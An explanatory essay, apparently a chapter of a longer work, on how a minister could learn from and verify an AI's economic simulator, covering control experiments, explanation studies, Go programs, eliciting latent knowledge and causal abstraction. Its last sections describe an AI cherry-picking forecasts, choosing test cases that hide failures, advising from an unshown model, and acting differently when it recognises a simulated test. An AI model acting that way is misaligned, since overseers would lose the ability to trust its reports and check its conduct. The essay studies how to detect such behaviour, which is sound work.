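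Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled a system better tended to answer questions about it worse. Some psychologists concluded that people have two competing ways of learning, one of which they can't put into words. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) suggests a simpler explanation. Good players keep the output near 9, so they see fewer combinations of output and workers than bad players, whose output varies more. Because the questions cover the whole range, bad players have more relevant experience.

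In a test of this, 38 students in Bonn each played 60 turns and then answered 12 questions. In the second half of the game, students who had seen more combinations were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students got 56% of the questions right about combinations they had seen during the game, and 39% right about those they hadn't.

The direct correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily have been chance. It became strongly negative when Buchner and colleagues excluded ten students who seemed to have learned either very little or nearly everything. But they chose whom to exclude using the same two scores, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears.

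A central bank that keeps inflation near its target for twenty years is in a similar position to the good players, because it has little experience of what its tools do when inflation is high. With a simulator, its staff could test those tools under high inflation without putting the real economy through it.

But people who see more conditions don't always learn more. In a second experiment, with 81 students, one group had the same target for all 60 turns and the other had a new target every 20 turns. The group with changing targets saw more combinations (39.5 on average, compared with 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7). Guessing would have given about 6. Buchner and colleagues hadn't expected this result. The students with changing targets did relatively well on questions about the extremes, such as what happens when the factory hires as few workers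 as possible. Output then falls to its minimum whatever it was before, so a very simple rule gives the answer.

Reading the equation would have helped all these students more than another 60 turns. Anyone who has the equation can rearrange it to find how many workers to hire:

```
workers = (target + last output) / 2
```

After an output of 7, for example, the player should hire 8. Even with the random changes, this rule would keep the output on target in about 25 of every 30 turns. The first group of students in Bonn hit the target in about 9 of their last 30 turns. Some of them might have found the rule if they had played much longer. But no one has an equation this short for a whole economy, so the comparison is most relevant to small parts of one.

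### Watching, steering and being told

The minister might leave the simulator to her staff and watch the results. In *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment*, Osman and Speekenbrink (2012) compared people who learned about a system by changing several inputs to steer an outcome with people who learned by watching the inputs change and predicting the outcome. In a study of 60 people, the predictors could control the system as well as the controllers after a short time to get used to it. In a second study, of 28 people, both groups knew equally well how the inputs affected the outcome. The controllers had an advantage overall, but the two groups learned much the same things.

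A minister who watches may therefore not lose much, provided her staff show her a fair selection of runs. It may help if she predicts each result before seeing it, as the second group did. But these studies were small, and they don't show that people can learn causes from ordinary economic records, in which several things usually change at once for related reasons.

Her staff could also tell her how the variables affect each other before she starts. *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (2017) describes an experiment in which people tried to control a system based on the dynamics of climate change, where effects were delayed and not proportional to their causes. People who first learned how the variables affected each other controlled the system better, whether or not the story they heard was about the climate. The researchers think people could hardly have worked out such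 a system just by observing the effects of their own decisions.

This seems to conflict with Berry and Broadbent's finding that instruction alone didn't improve control. Delays may explain the difference. The sugar factory responds immediately, so a player can do fairly well by adjusting the workforce after each result. When the response is delayed, the latest result mostly reflects earlier decisions, and a player who doesn't know this will draw the wrong lesson from it. An economy is more like the delayed system, so someone who learned even a rough list of causes and delays from a readable account might learn much more from a simulator.

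What people already know about economics may matter too. In the Tailorshop, a simulation in which people manage a small clothing company, participants with better numerical reasoning performed better. According to *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (2018), all of this advantage was associated with prior knowledge. Good reasoners may have learned more economics beforehand, or may have been better at using what they knew to guess how the company worked. The study compared people but didn't teach them anything, so it can't show how much a course in economics would help. Knowledge would plausibly help, though, because users of a simulator have to think of things to try.

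### Why delays are hard to learn

Suppose a shopkeeper sells 10 sacks of flour a week, tries to keep 30 in stock, and receives each order three weeks after placing it. One week, a leak ruins 10 sacks. She orders the usual 10 plus another 10 to replace them. The extra sacks haven't arrived by the following week, so the stock is still 10 short and she orders 20 again. She does the same the week after. In total, she orders 30 extra sacks to replace 10. A more careful shopkeeper would remember the extra order already on its way and go back to ordering 10.

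| Week | Stock if she forgets earlier orders | Stock if she counts them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 50 | 30 |
| 8 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 12 | 20 | 30 |
| 14 | 60 | 30 |

Sales stayed at 10 a week, so the shopkeeper caused all the later swings herself. People make this mistake in the beer game, a classroom exercise in which players manage the stocks of a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders from the next, and deliveries take time. Players typically cause large swings in orders and stocks because they don't allow enough for orders that haven't arrived. They often blame changing customer demand, understandably, since each can see only one part of the chain.

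The problem remains even when people have complete information. *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making* describes an experiment in which participants managed a simulated economy and had to invest in enough equipment to meet demand. They were told exactly how the economy worked and could see the current value of every variable and everything that had happened so far, but most of them still produced costly swings.

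Sterman (1988) had people manage investment in a standard model economy, in which rising demand leads firms to buy equipment and those purchases raise demand further. The participants consistently did worse than they could have. Sterman then wrote a short rule for how they made decisions, and it fitted their actual decisions very well. Computer simulations showed that the estimated rules could produce chaos. An AI that had learned the rule could have predicted these people's decisions well, even if they couldn't have described the rule themselves.

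Such results suggest that a readable account isn't enough, because the participants had one and still managed the economy badly. They also had to accept the consequences of each decision, as governments do. With a simulator, a minister could try a plan, see the swing it caused, and discard it before it did any harm.

Mark Paich and John Sterman (1993) tested whether people would learn from repeated attempts. Participants managed a new product from its launch, setting its price and deciding how much production capacity to build. Sales grew quickly as customers told others about the product, then fell once most people who wanted it had bought one. A manager who expected the growth to continue would build far too much capacity. Participants did this several times, in markets where these effects were stronger or weaker.

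Participants' average results improved with practice but remained far below what was possible. They did much worse when the effects were strong, and practice did not reduce this disadvantage. They seem to have learned some useful habits without learning how growth led to the later fall in sales. The experiment can't rule out that many more attempts, or some teaching between attempts, would have helped.

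A simulator does remove the obstacle of slow feedback. A central bank that meets eight times a year needs seven and a half years to make 60 decisions, the number each student made in the sugar factory task. In a simulator, its staff could make 60 decisions in an afternoon and see the delayed effects of all of them. But participants in the simulated markets also had fast feedback, so it may not be enough by itself. They might have learned more from controlled comparisons, such as running the same market twice and changing only the capacity. Paich and Sterman's participants could change their strategy between attempts, but they were trying to make money rather than isolate a cause.

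### Predicting what a model will say

Researchers have also measured how well people can use a readable account. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people short lists of rules about what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed. A rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables when it rains. Since participants knew nothing about the aliens, they had to rely on the rules. With the rules in front of them, they chose a suitable meal or medicine, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one fact would change whether a suggestion was right. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

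Each new concept in the rules added about 6 seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer. An extra line added only about 1 second, and repeating the same terms had no clear effect. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the researchers defined a concept separately and referred to it by name than when they wrote it out wherever it occurred. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants could take as long as they needed and knew that accuracy mattered more than speed.

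This is a minor problem for Ruthenis's plan, because a world model with thousands of newly defined terms could be slow to use even if each definition was short. But the participants were new to the concepts, whereas economists use "inflation" every day and don't have to look it up. New terms may become much easier to use with practice, but the experiment didn't measure this.

The what-if questions took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a meal or medicine, and people got more of them wrong. These are the questions a minister would most want to ask, and a computer running the same rules could answer them immediately. It would therefore be useful to have both a simulator to give the answers and a set of rules to help people see why the answers change.

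Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a more realistic task, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the facts and the resulting price. People who saw the formula with two facts were best at predicting the model's price for a new apartment. Lage and colleagues note that people found the model harder to predict when its formula was hidden, even after seeing it price many apartments. A user who can only run a model might likewise need a lot of practice to predict its results.

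However, when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the formula were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. So a readable model isn't always safer. Doctors caught the mistake in the asthma graph, but someone pricing apartments quickly may see a clear formula and assume that the result is sensible.

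When a language model explains itself in words, people can test the explanation by using it to predict the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turns this test into a measure. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a person would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. That explanation may accurately describe how the model answers, even though it is wrong about birds. In a real example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork. When the researchers asked about pork belly in Casablanca, it said the dish would not be hard to find.

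The researchers collected explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their answers to yes-or-no questions. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and paid readers who had passed an 11-question test judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The explanations implied an answer to about 59% of the related questions. On those questions, the implied answer matched the model's actual answer 77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time with GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing between yes and no. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference.

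Readers also rated how convincing the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well people could use the explanations to predict the model. Different people's ratings of the same explanation had a correlation of about 0.38, so noise alone doesn't explain the result. Training an AI to give explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make it easier to predict. The models in this experiment date from 2023, and more recent ones may be more consistent, but a minister would still have to test an explanation on new questions before relying on it.

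Work in psychology makes this result less surprising. Weld and Bansal cite a finding that people prefer an explanation with one cause to one with two, even when the two-cause explanation is more likely to be true. They also cite evidence that merely giving people an explanation of a claim makes them more inclined to believe it. A minister might prefer "landlords will absorb the subsidy" as an explanation of higher rents to a combination of slow building, cheaper mortgages and new arrivals, only because it is simpler.

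Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), recommends judging separately whether an explanation seems reasonable, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps people do what they are trying to do. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. A simulator needs similar scrutiny, because an animated map of rents rising across a city could be convincing without being correct, or without teaching anyone what made the rents rise.

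### Learning from Go and chess programs

People have learned a lot from game-playing programs that they can't read. Weld and Bansal say that AlphaGo revolutionised people's understanding of Go. To measure how much professionals improved, researchers led by Minkyu Shin later used a strong Go program to evaluate more than five million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, comparing each with the program's own choice. The quality of professional moves improved markedly after programs became better than people. Professionals also played new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before.

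Some of this improvement could have come from memorising the programs' favourite openings, which takes effort but not much understanding. Professionals may also have improved for other reasons, which are hard to rule out without a comparable group who had never heard of AlphaGo. But the improvement was large and came soon after the programs appeared, so the programs probably caused much of it.

In an earlier study, Shin and colleagues compared two stages in this history. At first, professionals could study AlphaGo's games, including Move 37, but couldn't get its evaluation of other moves. Later, free programs such as Leela Zero let them enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, each move's estimated chance of winning, and how the game might continue. The professionals' decisions improved mainly in the second stage. Part of that improvement might have been a delayed effect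 of the published games, since players need time to absorb new ideas.

What Go players have learned from Go programs is some of the best evidence for the view that a model people can run is explanation enough. A Go program's parameters are as unreadable as those of other neural networks, but players learned by testing moves on it. For example, they tried the move they would have made and saw how the program took advantage of it. Each test answers a what-if question immediately, and a player can run hundreds in an evening. Professionals can also draw on decades of experience to interpret the results, and can discuss them with each other.

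Lisa Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether a program's ideas can be taught. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the ones that another network could learn from examples and that didn't seem to occur in human games. They then gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters first chose their own moves, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set.

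The grandmasters learned from examples, so the researchers didn't have to translate the concepts into words. An AGI might be able to teach an economic concept that has no name in a similar way, by selecting simulated economies that illustrate it and letting economists predict what happens next. But the study tested only four grandmasters. It also had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement might have come from getting used to the unusual positions. The researchers had also chosen concepts that were relatively easy to teach. The result suggests that the best human players can learn some of a program's unfamiliar ideas, but it doesn't show what proportion they can learn.

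### From board games to economies

Go has fixed rules, and players who copied a bad program would soon start losing. A minister who practises with a simulated economy gets feedback just as quickly, but only about the simulation. If the simulated households react too strongly to taxes, she will learn to expect the same reaction from real ones, and she may be more confident about it than someone who had never used the simulator. After she changes a real tax, she might not discover her mistake for several years, and even then other events could explain why the result differed from what she expected.

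Running a simulator is therefore most likely to teach her something when its mechanisms are close to the real ones, it gives results quickly, and she compares runs that differ in only one respect. She will probably learn more if she already knows some economics and has to commit to a prediction before each run. If she learned from the simulated crash that forced selling and trend following reinforce each other, for example, she could apply this to a market she had never simulated.

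If she practises only to hit one target, she may learn to hit it without learning much else, as the players in the sugar factory did. That could be enough for a routine job in stable conditions. A bank employee who adjusts the cash in a network of cash machines each day doesn't need a theory of why people withdraw money. But this kind of practice would be a poor way to prepare for a financial crisis, because her habits might no longer work and she wouldn't know which ones depended on conditions that had changed.

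The easiest way to test whether she has learned anything general is to ask her about policies she hasn't run. Suppose she has spent a week simulating housing subsidies of different sizes. Her staff could ask her to predict the effects of a rent limit or a new railway line, then simulate both. If her predictions were better than they would have been a week earlier, the simulator would have taught her something about the simulated housing market. The first real subsidy would still test both her understanding and the simulator's accuracy.

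## Checking what a model's variables stand for, and whether the simulation shown is the one the AI uses

A minister who tests her housing subsidy in an AI's simulator might see a line marked "rent" go up by 20%. If the line measures rents in newly signed leases, and a tenth of tenants sign a new lease each year, the average tenant will pay only about 2% more in the first year. If it measures what all tenants pay, the average tenant will pay 20% more. The simulator could be right either way, so she has to find out what the line measures. She also needs to know whether the AI uses this simulator when it advises her, or another model it hasn't shown her.

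### The market without its labels

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth suggests removing a model's labels and trying to work out again what each part stands for. Without labels, the growers' market looks like this:

```
a(t) = 100 − 2 × x(t)
b(t) = 10 + x(t−1)
a(t) = b(t)
```

The same lines could describe engineers. Then x is an engineer's starting salary in thousands, a is the number of engineers that firms want to hire, and b is the number who graduate. Students choose their course by looking at current salaries and graduate a few years later. If the salary starts at 40, it falls to 25 for the next class and then rises to 32.5, as the crop price did. If the government hires 18 engineers from every class, the salary settles at 36, as the crop price did when the government bought 18 units a season. Someone who found these three lines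 inside an AI would know exactly how the system behaved, but couldn't tell whether the lines described crops or engineers.

Wentworth thinks labels can even do harm. People looking at a neural network at least know they don't understand what its parts mean, whereas the word "sprinkler" on a diagram makes them think they do. But a model's structure is useful even without names. One commenter said it would be huge progress to discover that a network was doing standard probability calculations on a big diagram of causes, even if nobody could name anything in the diagram, and Wentworth partly agreed. Similarly, the three lines above show that the swings in x die out, whatever x stands for.

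One way to recover the names is to compare the variables with measurements. An economist with records of crop prices and engineers' salaries could soon tell which of them x follows. But two variables can have the same values for a century and still mean different things. In the original market, growers always expected last season's price, so "last season's price" and "expected price" were the same number every year. They differ only once the farm ministry publishes a forecast that growers believe. If last season's price was 40 and the forecast is 30, the expected price is 30. An economist who had chosen the wrong name from the old records would not discover the mistake until the two variables differed.

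The AI could also write its simulator as ordinary code, with descriptive names such as `expected_price`. Accurate names would help readers a lot, but the program would run just as well if `expected_price` held last season's harvest. The minister's staff could use Wentworth's suggestion to check the names. They could replace every name with a random string, ask an economist or a different AI to name the variables from what the code does with them, and compare the two sets of names.

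Xuan hoped that language models could name the variables. Byrnes replied by asking how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics, or that Martin Luther King used to write a speech. Economics is easier in one way, because statistical agencies have already defined thousands of quantities. But some of an AI's advantage over economists might come from quantities that no agency has defined.

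### When the AI's concepts don't match ours

A label can be accurate only if some part of the AI's model corresponds to the human word. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, considers what happens when that correspondence is complicated.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the video from a camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI picks actions that lead to a video people like. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, so that the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably had to infer that the diamond would be gone. To get this information out, they consider adding a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's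 internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language.

In an economy, official statistics take the place of the camera. Suppose a government caps rents at 900 a month, down from 1,000, and landlords then charge an unrecorded monthly fee of 150. Tenants now pay 1,050, but the official figure is 900. An AI might predict the official figures very well and also represent the fees, because the fees affect where people move and what else they buy. The minister asks whether tenants will pay less under the cap.

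One kind of reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds whatever in the predictor represents tenants' payments, translates it into the human concept, and answers no. Another kind, which they call the human simulator, works out what an economist would conclude from the official figures and answers yes. It simulates a person's reasoning rather than an economy, so "imitator" is a less confusing name here.

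People can train a reporter only on questions whose answers they are sure of. On those questions, the translator and the imitator give the same answers, so there is no obvious reason why training would produce one instead of the other. If people sometimes get the training answers wrong, the imitator will score better, because it makes the same mistakes. This is a serious concern in economics, where experts are often wrong or disagree.

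Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would separate the two. Someone who had secretly charged such fees could provide the correct answers in cases that would fool other people. But an imitator could learn to check for every trick a person might think of and still miss one that relied on something no person understood. AI assistants could teach people more, but even with such help, a model may learn some things through training much more easily than people can learn them through science.

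People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might not include familiar concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from principles of sociology that never mention any individual's beliefs or preferences. A minister with such a model of housing could forecast the official figures, but might not know how to use it to find out whether tenants were better off.

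Another approach is to penalise the imitator for its complexity. An imitator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But as AI improves and its concepts become less like ours, the dictionary could keep growing until it is more complex than the model of human reasoning, which stays the same size. A penalty for computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

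A runnable model makes one of their ideas easy to try. The minister's staff could simulate the rent cap twice, with a newspaper exposing the fees after a year in the second run only. Tenants pay the same in the first year of both runs, so a translator would give the same answer about that year each time. An imitator that reasons from the whole record of each run might say that tenants paid less in the first run and more in the second, because economists would know about the fees only in the second. A more sophisticated imitator could keep its answers consistent, but that would be harder.

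None of the methods Christiano and colleagues describe solves the problem to their satisfaction. But they wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method once they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. They show that training could produce an imitator, but don't estimate how often it would.

They also suggest that running a model might help people work out what its parts mean. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe gave us their code and a computer to run it on. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code. But if people could watch themselves in the simulation, they might work out within a few years which parts of the code corresponded to familiar things. The right match could seem obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues don't think this is enough, because they want a procedure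 for recognising the right match in any model. An economist might have an easier job, since she could start by looking for places in the simulation where something was bought or sold.

### Translations that are too long to use

Wentworth expects most human concepts to have fairly short translations into an AI's terms, in line with the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he attributes the opposite expectation to Eliezer Yudkowsky and considers what would follow if it were correct. A faithful translation of a human concept could then be very long in the AI's internal language and, in the most extreme case, wouldn't fit inside the AI at all. Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

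A translation can involve a huge number of items and still be short. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that has a separate variable for what is at each point in space, but none for the diamond's location. A few lines of code could check every point and report where the diamond is. If an AI represented an economy as billions of payments, similar code could calculate total rent by adding up the payments for housing.

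The translation gets long when it needs many exceptions. A cleaner may get a room as part of her wages, a son may pay his mother for his old bedroom, and a family may pay the landlord's electricity bill in return for a lower rent. A shorter translation that left out these cases could be nearly right today. But a new tax on rent might lead more people to make such arrangements, and the shorter translation would be wrong under that tax.

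In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky expected AI and human concepts to overlap most in plain predictions about the natural world. He wouldn't be surprised, for example, to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts involving actions, and least for those that depend on the thinker's make-up, such as "easy to understand". Another commenter replied that people's behaviour depends on what they want, so an AI that predicts people well will probably represent what they want fairly explicitly.

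That reply suggests that an AI's model of an economy would include prices, wages and debts, because people see these numbers and act on them. It gives less reason to expect a concept like "affordable housing", which a minister might care about more than any of these, because that concept depends on what people think a household should have to pay.

### Economic facts that a model holds but doesn't report

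Current language models contain economic information that is missing from their answers. In a Bank of England study, *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave language models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the numbers the models wrote next. They also recorded the hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it reads the sentence, and fitted a simple formula to them. For each sentence, the formula multiplied 4,096 hidden numbers by fixed weights and added the results.

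The table gives some results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the estimates rank all the counties or firms correctly, and a score of 0 means they do no better than a random order.

| Quantity | Estimate from hidden states | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population (US counties) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate (US counties) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue (US counties) | 0.71 | 0.41 |
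| Businesses per 100,000 people (US counties) | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Total assets (US listed firms) | 0.93 | 0.81 |

For common statistics, the written answers were as good as the hidden states or slightly better, but the hidden states were much better for several obscure ones. The researchers tested the formula on counties in states it hadn't been fitted to, and it usually needed only a few dozen correct figures to work well. Reasoning at length before answering did not consistently improve a model's answers.

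The model may not have been hiding anything. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training models not to make things up may also have made them less likely or able to guess. It is also unclear how far the model had an estimate of overdue mortgages. It might have represented a county's income, location and main industries, and fitting the formula to the correct figures might have determined how to combine these into an estimate. In support of this, a network trained to read other statistics from the hidden states was usually less accurate on a new statistic than the model's written answers. But when the researchers also trained it on those written answers, errors included, it was almost always more accurate than the answers, even without any correct figures for the new statistic.

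These are facts about places and firms, so they don't show that the model had learned what would happen to mortgages if interest rates rose. They also don't show that it used the facts for anything. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that researchers can read information from part of a network that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

### What a model can put into words

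*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, studies which of its internal representations a model can talk about. For each word or part of a word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that, averaged over many texts, most directly made the model more likely to produce that word then or later. These patterns let them read a list of words from the model's activity as it worked, and change the activity to replace one concept with another.

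When researchers gave a model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in its activity, though it was in neither the phrase nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step of this kind, such replacements produced the intended new answer 54% to 70% of the time, depending on the model.

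The patterns that the model could put into words typically made up only 6–7% of the variation in its representation of a concept, yet they largely determined what it reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced these patterns with those of another item, that item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the representation.

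The model's reports could also differ from the information it used. Given a passage in Spanish, it correctly identified the language. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activity, it answered French and gave Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when they made the same change and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, it tracked the length of each line so that it could start a new one in the right place. No numbers appeared among the words until the researchers asked about the length, and changing the numbers altered its answer but not where it broke the lines. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with people, who can describe a deliberate plan but not the processes that adjust their posture.

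An economic AI might work in a similar way. If the minister asked which interest rate it was assuming, it could answer from a representation it used for conversation, while a well-practised routine for pricing mortgages used a different representation. The answer might then be wrong about how the AI priced mortgages, even if the AI was not trying to mislead her.

The method has limits that matter for economics. It names concepts one vocabulary item at a time, so "bank run" might appear as two separate words that a reader has to connect. It also lists concepts without showing how they are related, so a list with "subsidy", "rent" and "builders" on it would show an economist what the AI was considering, but not which it thought affected which. The researchers think the method would be useful for monitoring an AI, but they don't claim it would catch every dangerous plan.

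### Changing the inside and watching the simulation

Suppose an AI shows the minister a simulator and says this is how it thinks about the market. Researchers could test the claim with a method called causal abstraction. They match each variable in the simulator with a part of the AI's network, change both in the same way, and see whether the results agree.

For example, suppose a network predicts the crop price from last season's price and the amount that hail destroys. The simulator has a step in between: growers plant 10 units plus last season's price, hail destroys some of the crop, and the price is half of 100 minus the harvest. The researchers think that certain neurons represent the amount planted. They run the network twice, copy the activity of those neurons from the second run, and paste it into the first. This is called an interchange intervention. The simulator predicts the result:

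| Run | Last price | Planted | Lost to hail | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Second | 20 | 30 | 0 | 35 |
| First, with planting from the second | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

If the network's prediction changes to 40, the neurons behave as they should according to the simulator. The original answers were 30 and 35, so the network couldn't have got 40 by repeating one of them. If it still predicts 30, the researchers have the wrong neurons, or the network doesn't use the amount planted.

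They repeat this with many pairs of runs and count how often the network and the simulator agree. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), 100% agreement means that the simpler model, here the simulator, describes the network exactly, and a lower score means that the description is approximate. The test addresses the weakness of only reading information from hidden states, because neurons with no effect on the output would fail it.

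A network may represent the amount planted across thousands of neurons that also represent other things. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore matches variables with linear combinations of neurons, which are weighted sums of their activity. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this approach to the language model Alpaca.

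Researchers could allow more complicated combinations, but then a high score may no longer be evidence of a real match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network perfectly with any algorithm if they put no limit on the combinations. In experiments, complicated combinations scored above 80% even on untrained networks with random parameters. A minister who heard that a simulator matched an AI's internals 80% of the time would need to ask how complicated the researchers had allowed the combinations to be. If they allow only simple ones, a high score is much better evidence, but they may miss something that the AI represents in a complicated way.

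The score also depends on which interventions the researchers try. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which ones to try. A simulator could score 99% in ordinary conditions and fail in most bank runs, and if the AI chose the test cases, it could leave out the bank runs.

The researchers also have to measure the right output. In the Spanish example, changing the language altered the model's statements about the passage but not its continuation of the passage. An AI might similarly use the simulator's variables to answer the minister's questions but ignore them when giving advice. Suppose it recommends buying 18 units of the crop to raise the price by 9 in the first season, which is correct if the slope of demand is 2. The researchers find where the network seems to represent the slope and change it to 4. If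 the AI's advice depends on that number, it should now recommend 36 units instead of 18.

Developers might also train an AI to use the simulator that it shows people. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to train a network so its internal steps match those of a chosen causal model. This would give the variables known meanings from the start. But if the chosen model left out something useful, such as the unrecorded fees, training for accurate forecasts would still reward the network for representing it outside the matched variables. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the AI's advice could change while those variables stayed the same.

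### Comparing forecasts with events

Even without access to the AI's internals, the minister can compare its forecasts, and those of the simulator it has shown her, with what happens. Suppose the AI's rent forecasts are wrong by 1% on average and the simulator's by 3%. If both had the same data, the AI must be using something that the simulator lacks. Equal accuracy would be weaker evidence that they were the same. For example, models of the two crop markets with identical price records would forecast equally well until the government started its food reserve.

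An AI that chose which of its forecasts to publish could look much more accurate than it was. If it made 100 forecasts and got 50 right, it could show her only those 50. Her staff should therefore choose the questions and record all the answers, from both the AI and the simulator, before the outcomes are known. They should also include some quantities that official statistics don't cover. After the rent cap, an AI could correctly forecast an official rent of 900 every month without mentioning the fees. A survey of how much money tenants had left after paying their landlords would show the effect of the fees.

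### Explanations that only a machine can follow

A computer can check some explanations that are too long for people to check. In the original growers' market, someone might claim that from any starting price between 0 and 60, the price will be within 0.1 of 30 after ten seasons. The proof is short. The price starts at most 30 away from 30, and that gap halves each season, so after ten seasons it is less than 0.03. A similar claim about a large AI's model might need a proof with millions of steps. The AI could write the proof, and a small, well-tested program could check each step. The minister would have to understand the claim and trust the program, but she wouldn't have to follow the proof.

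The Alignment Research Center has since worked on formal explanations of what neural networks do. People might be able to use these explanations without understanding them, for example to detect when a familiar forecast has an unfamiliar cause. If a model has always predicted low official rents because tenants were paying less, an explanation of its past forecasts would rely on that connection. Under the rent cap, the model would predict low official rents even though tenants were paying more. A computer could detect that the old explanation no longer applied and raise an alarm, even if nobody yet knew about the fees. The hardest part may be finding a good enough explanation of a large network's ordinary forecasts.

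A correct proof can still mislead people about what matters. The AI could prove that a subsidy lowers the average rent in its model without mentioning that the subsidy raises rents for the poorest tenth of tenants. Its proof could also use a variable called "rent" that excludes fees. The minister's staff would have to choose the claims they wanted proved and check separately what the words in them referred to. They would also need evidence that the model resembled the real housing market, because a proof about the model can't show that.

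### Choosing the cases to check

If people choose which cases to check at random, an AI can't show them only the favourable ones. Suppose 5% of its recommendations don't follow from the simulator it has shown people. If the minister's staff check 60 recommendations at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that doesn't follow. If the AI picks the 60, it can leave all of those out.

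Random checks are much less effective when mismatches are rare. If only one recommendation in 1,000 depends on a different model, the staff would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one. The mismatches might also all occur in financial crises, when the staff would have little time to check anything. It would be better to simulate many crises beforehand and test the AI's advice in those.

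But the AI might recognise that a crisis was simulated and behave differently in a real one. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence of this in safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's internal activity, and suppressing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The minister's staff could similarly suppress whatever in the AI represents the idea that a simulated crisis isn't real, and see whether its advice changes. If it does, the simulator that matched the AI's advice in ordinary tests may not match its advice in a real crisis. If the AI could recognise these tests without people being able to tell, that would be an example of asymmetric understanding.
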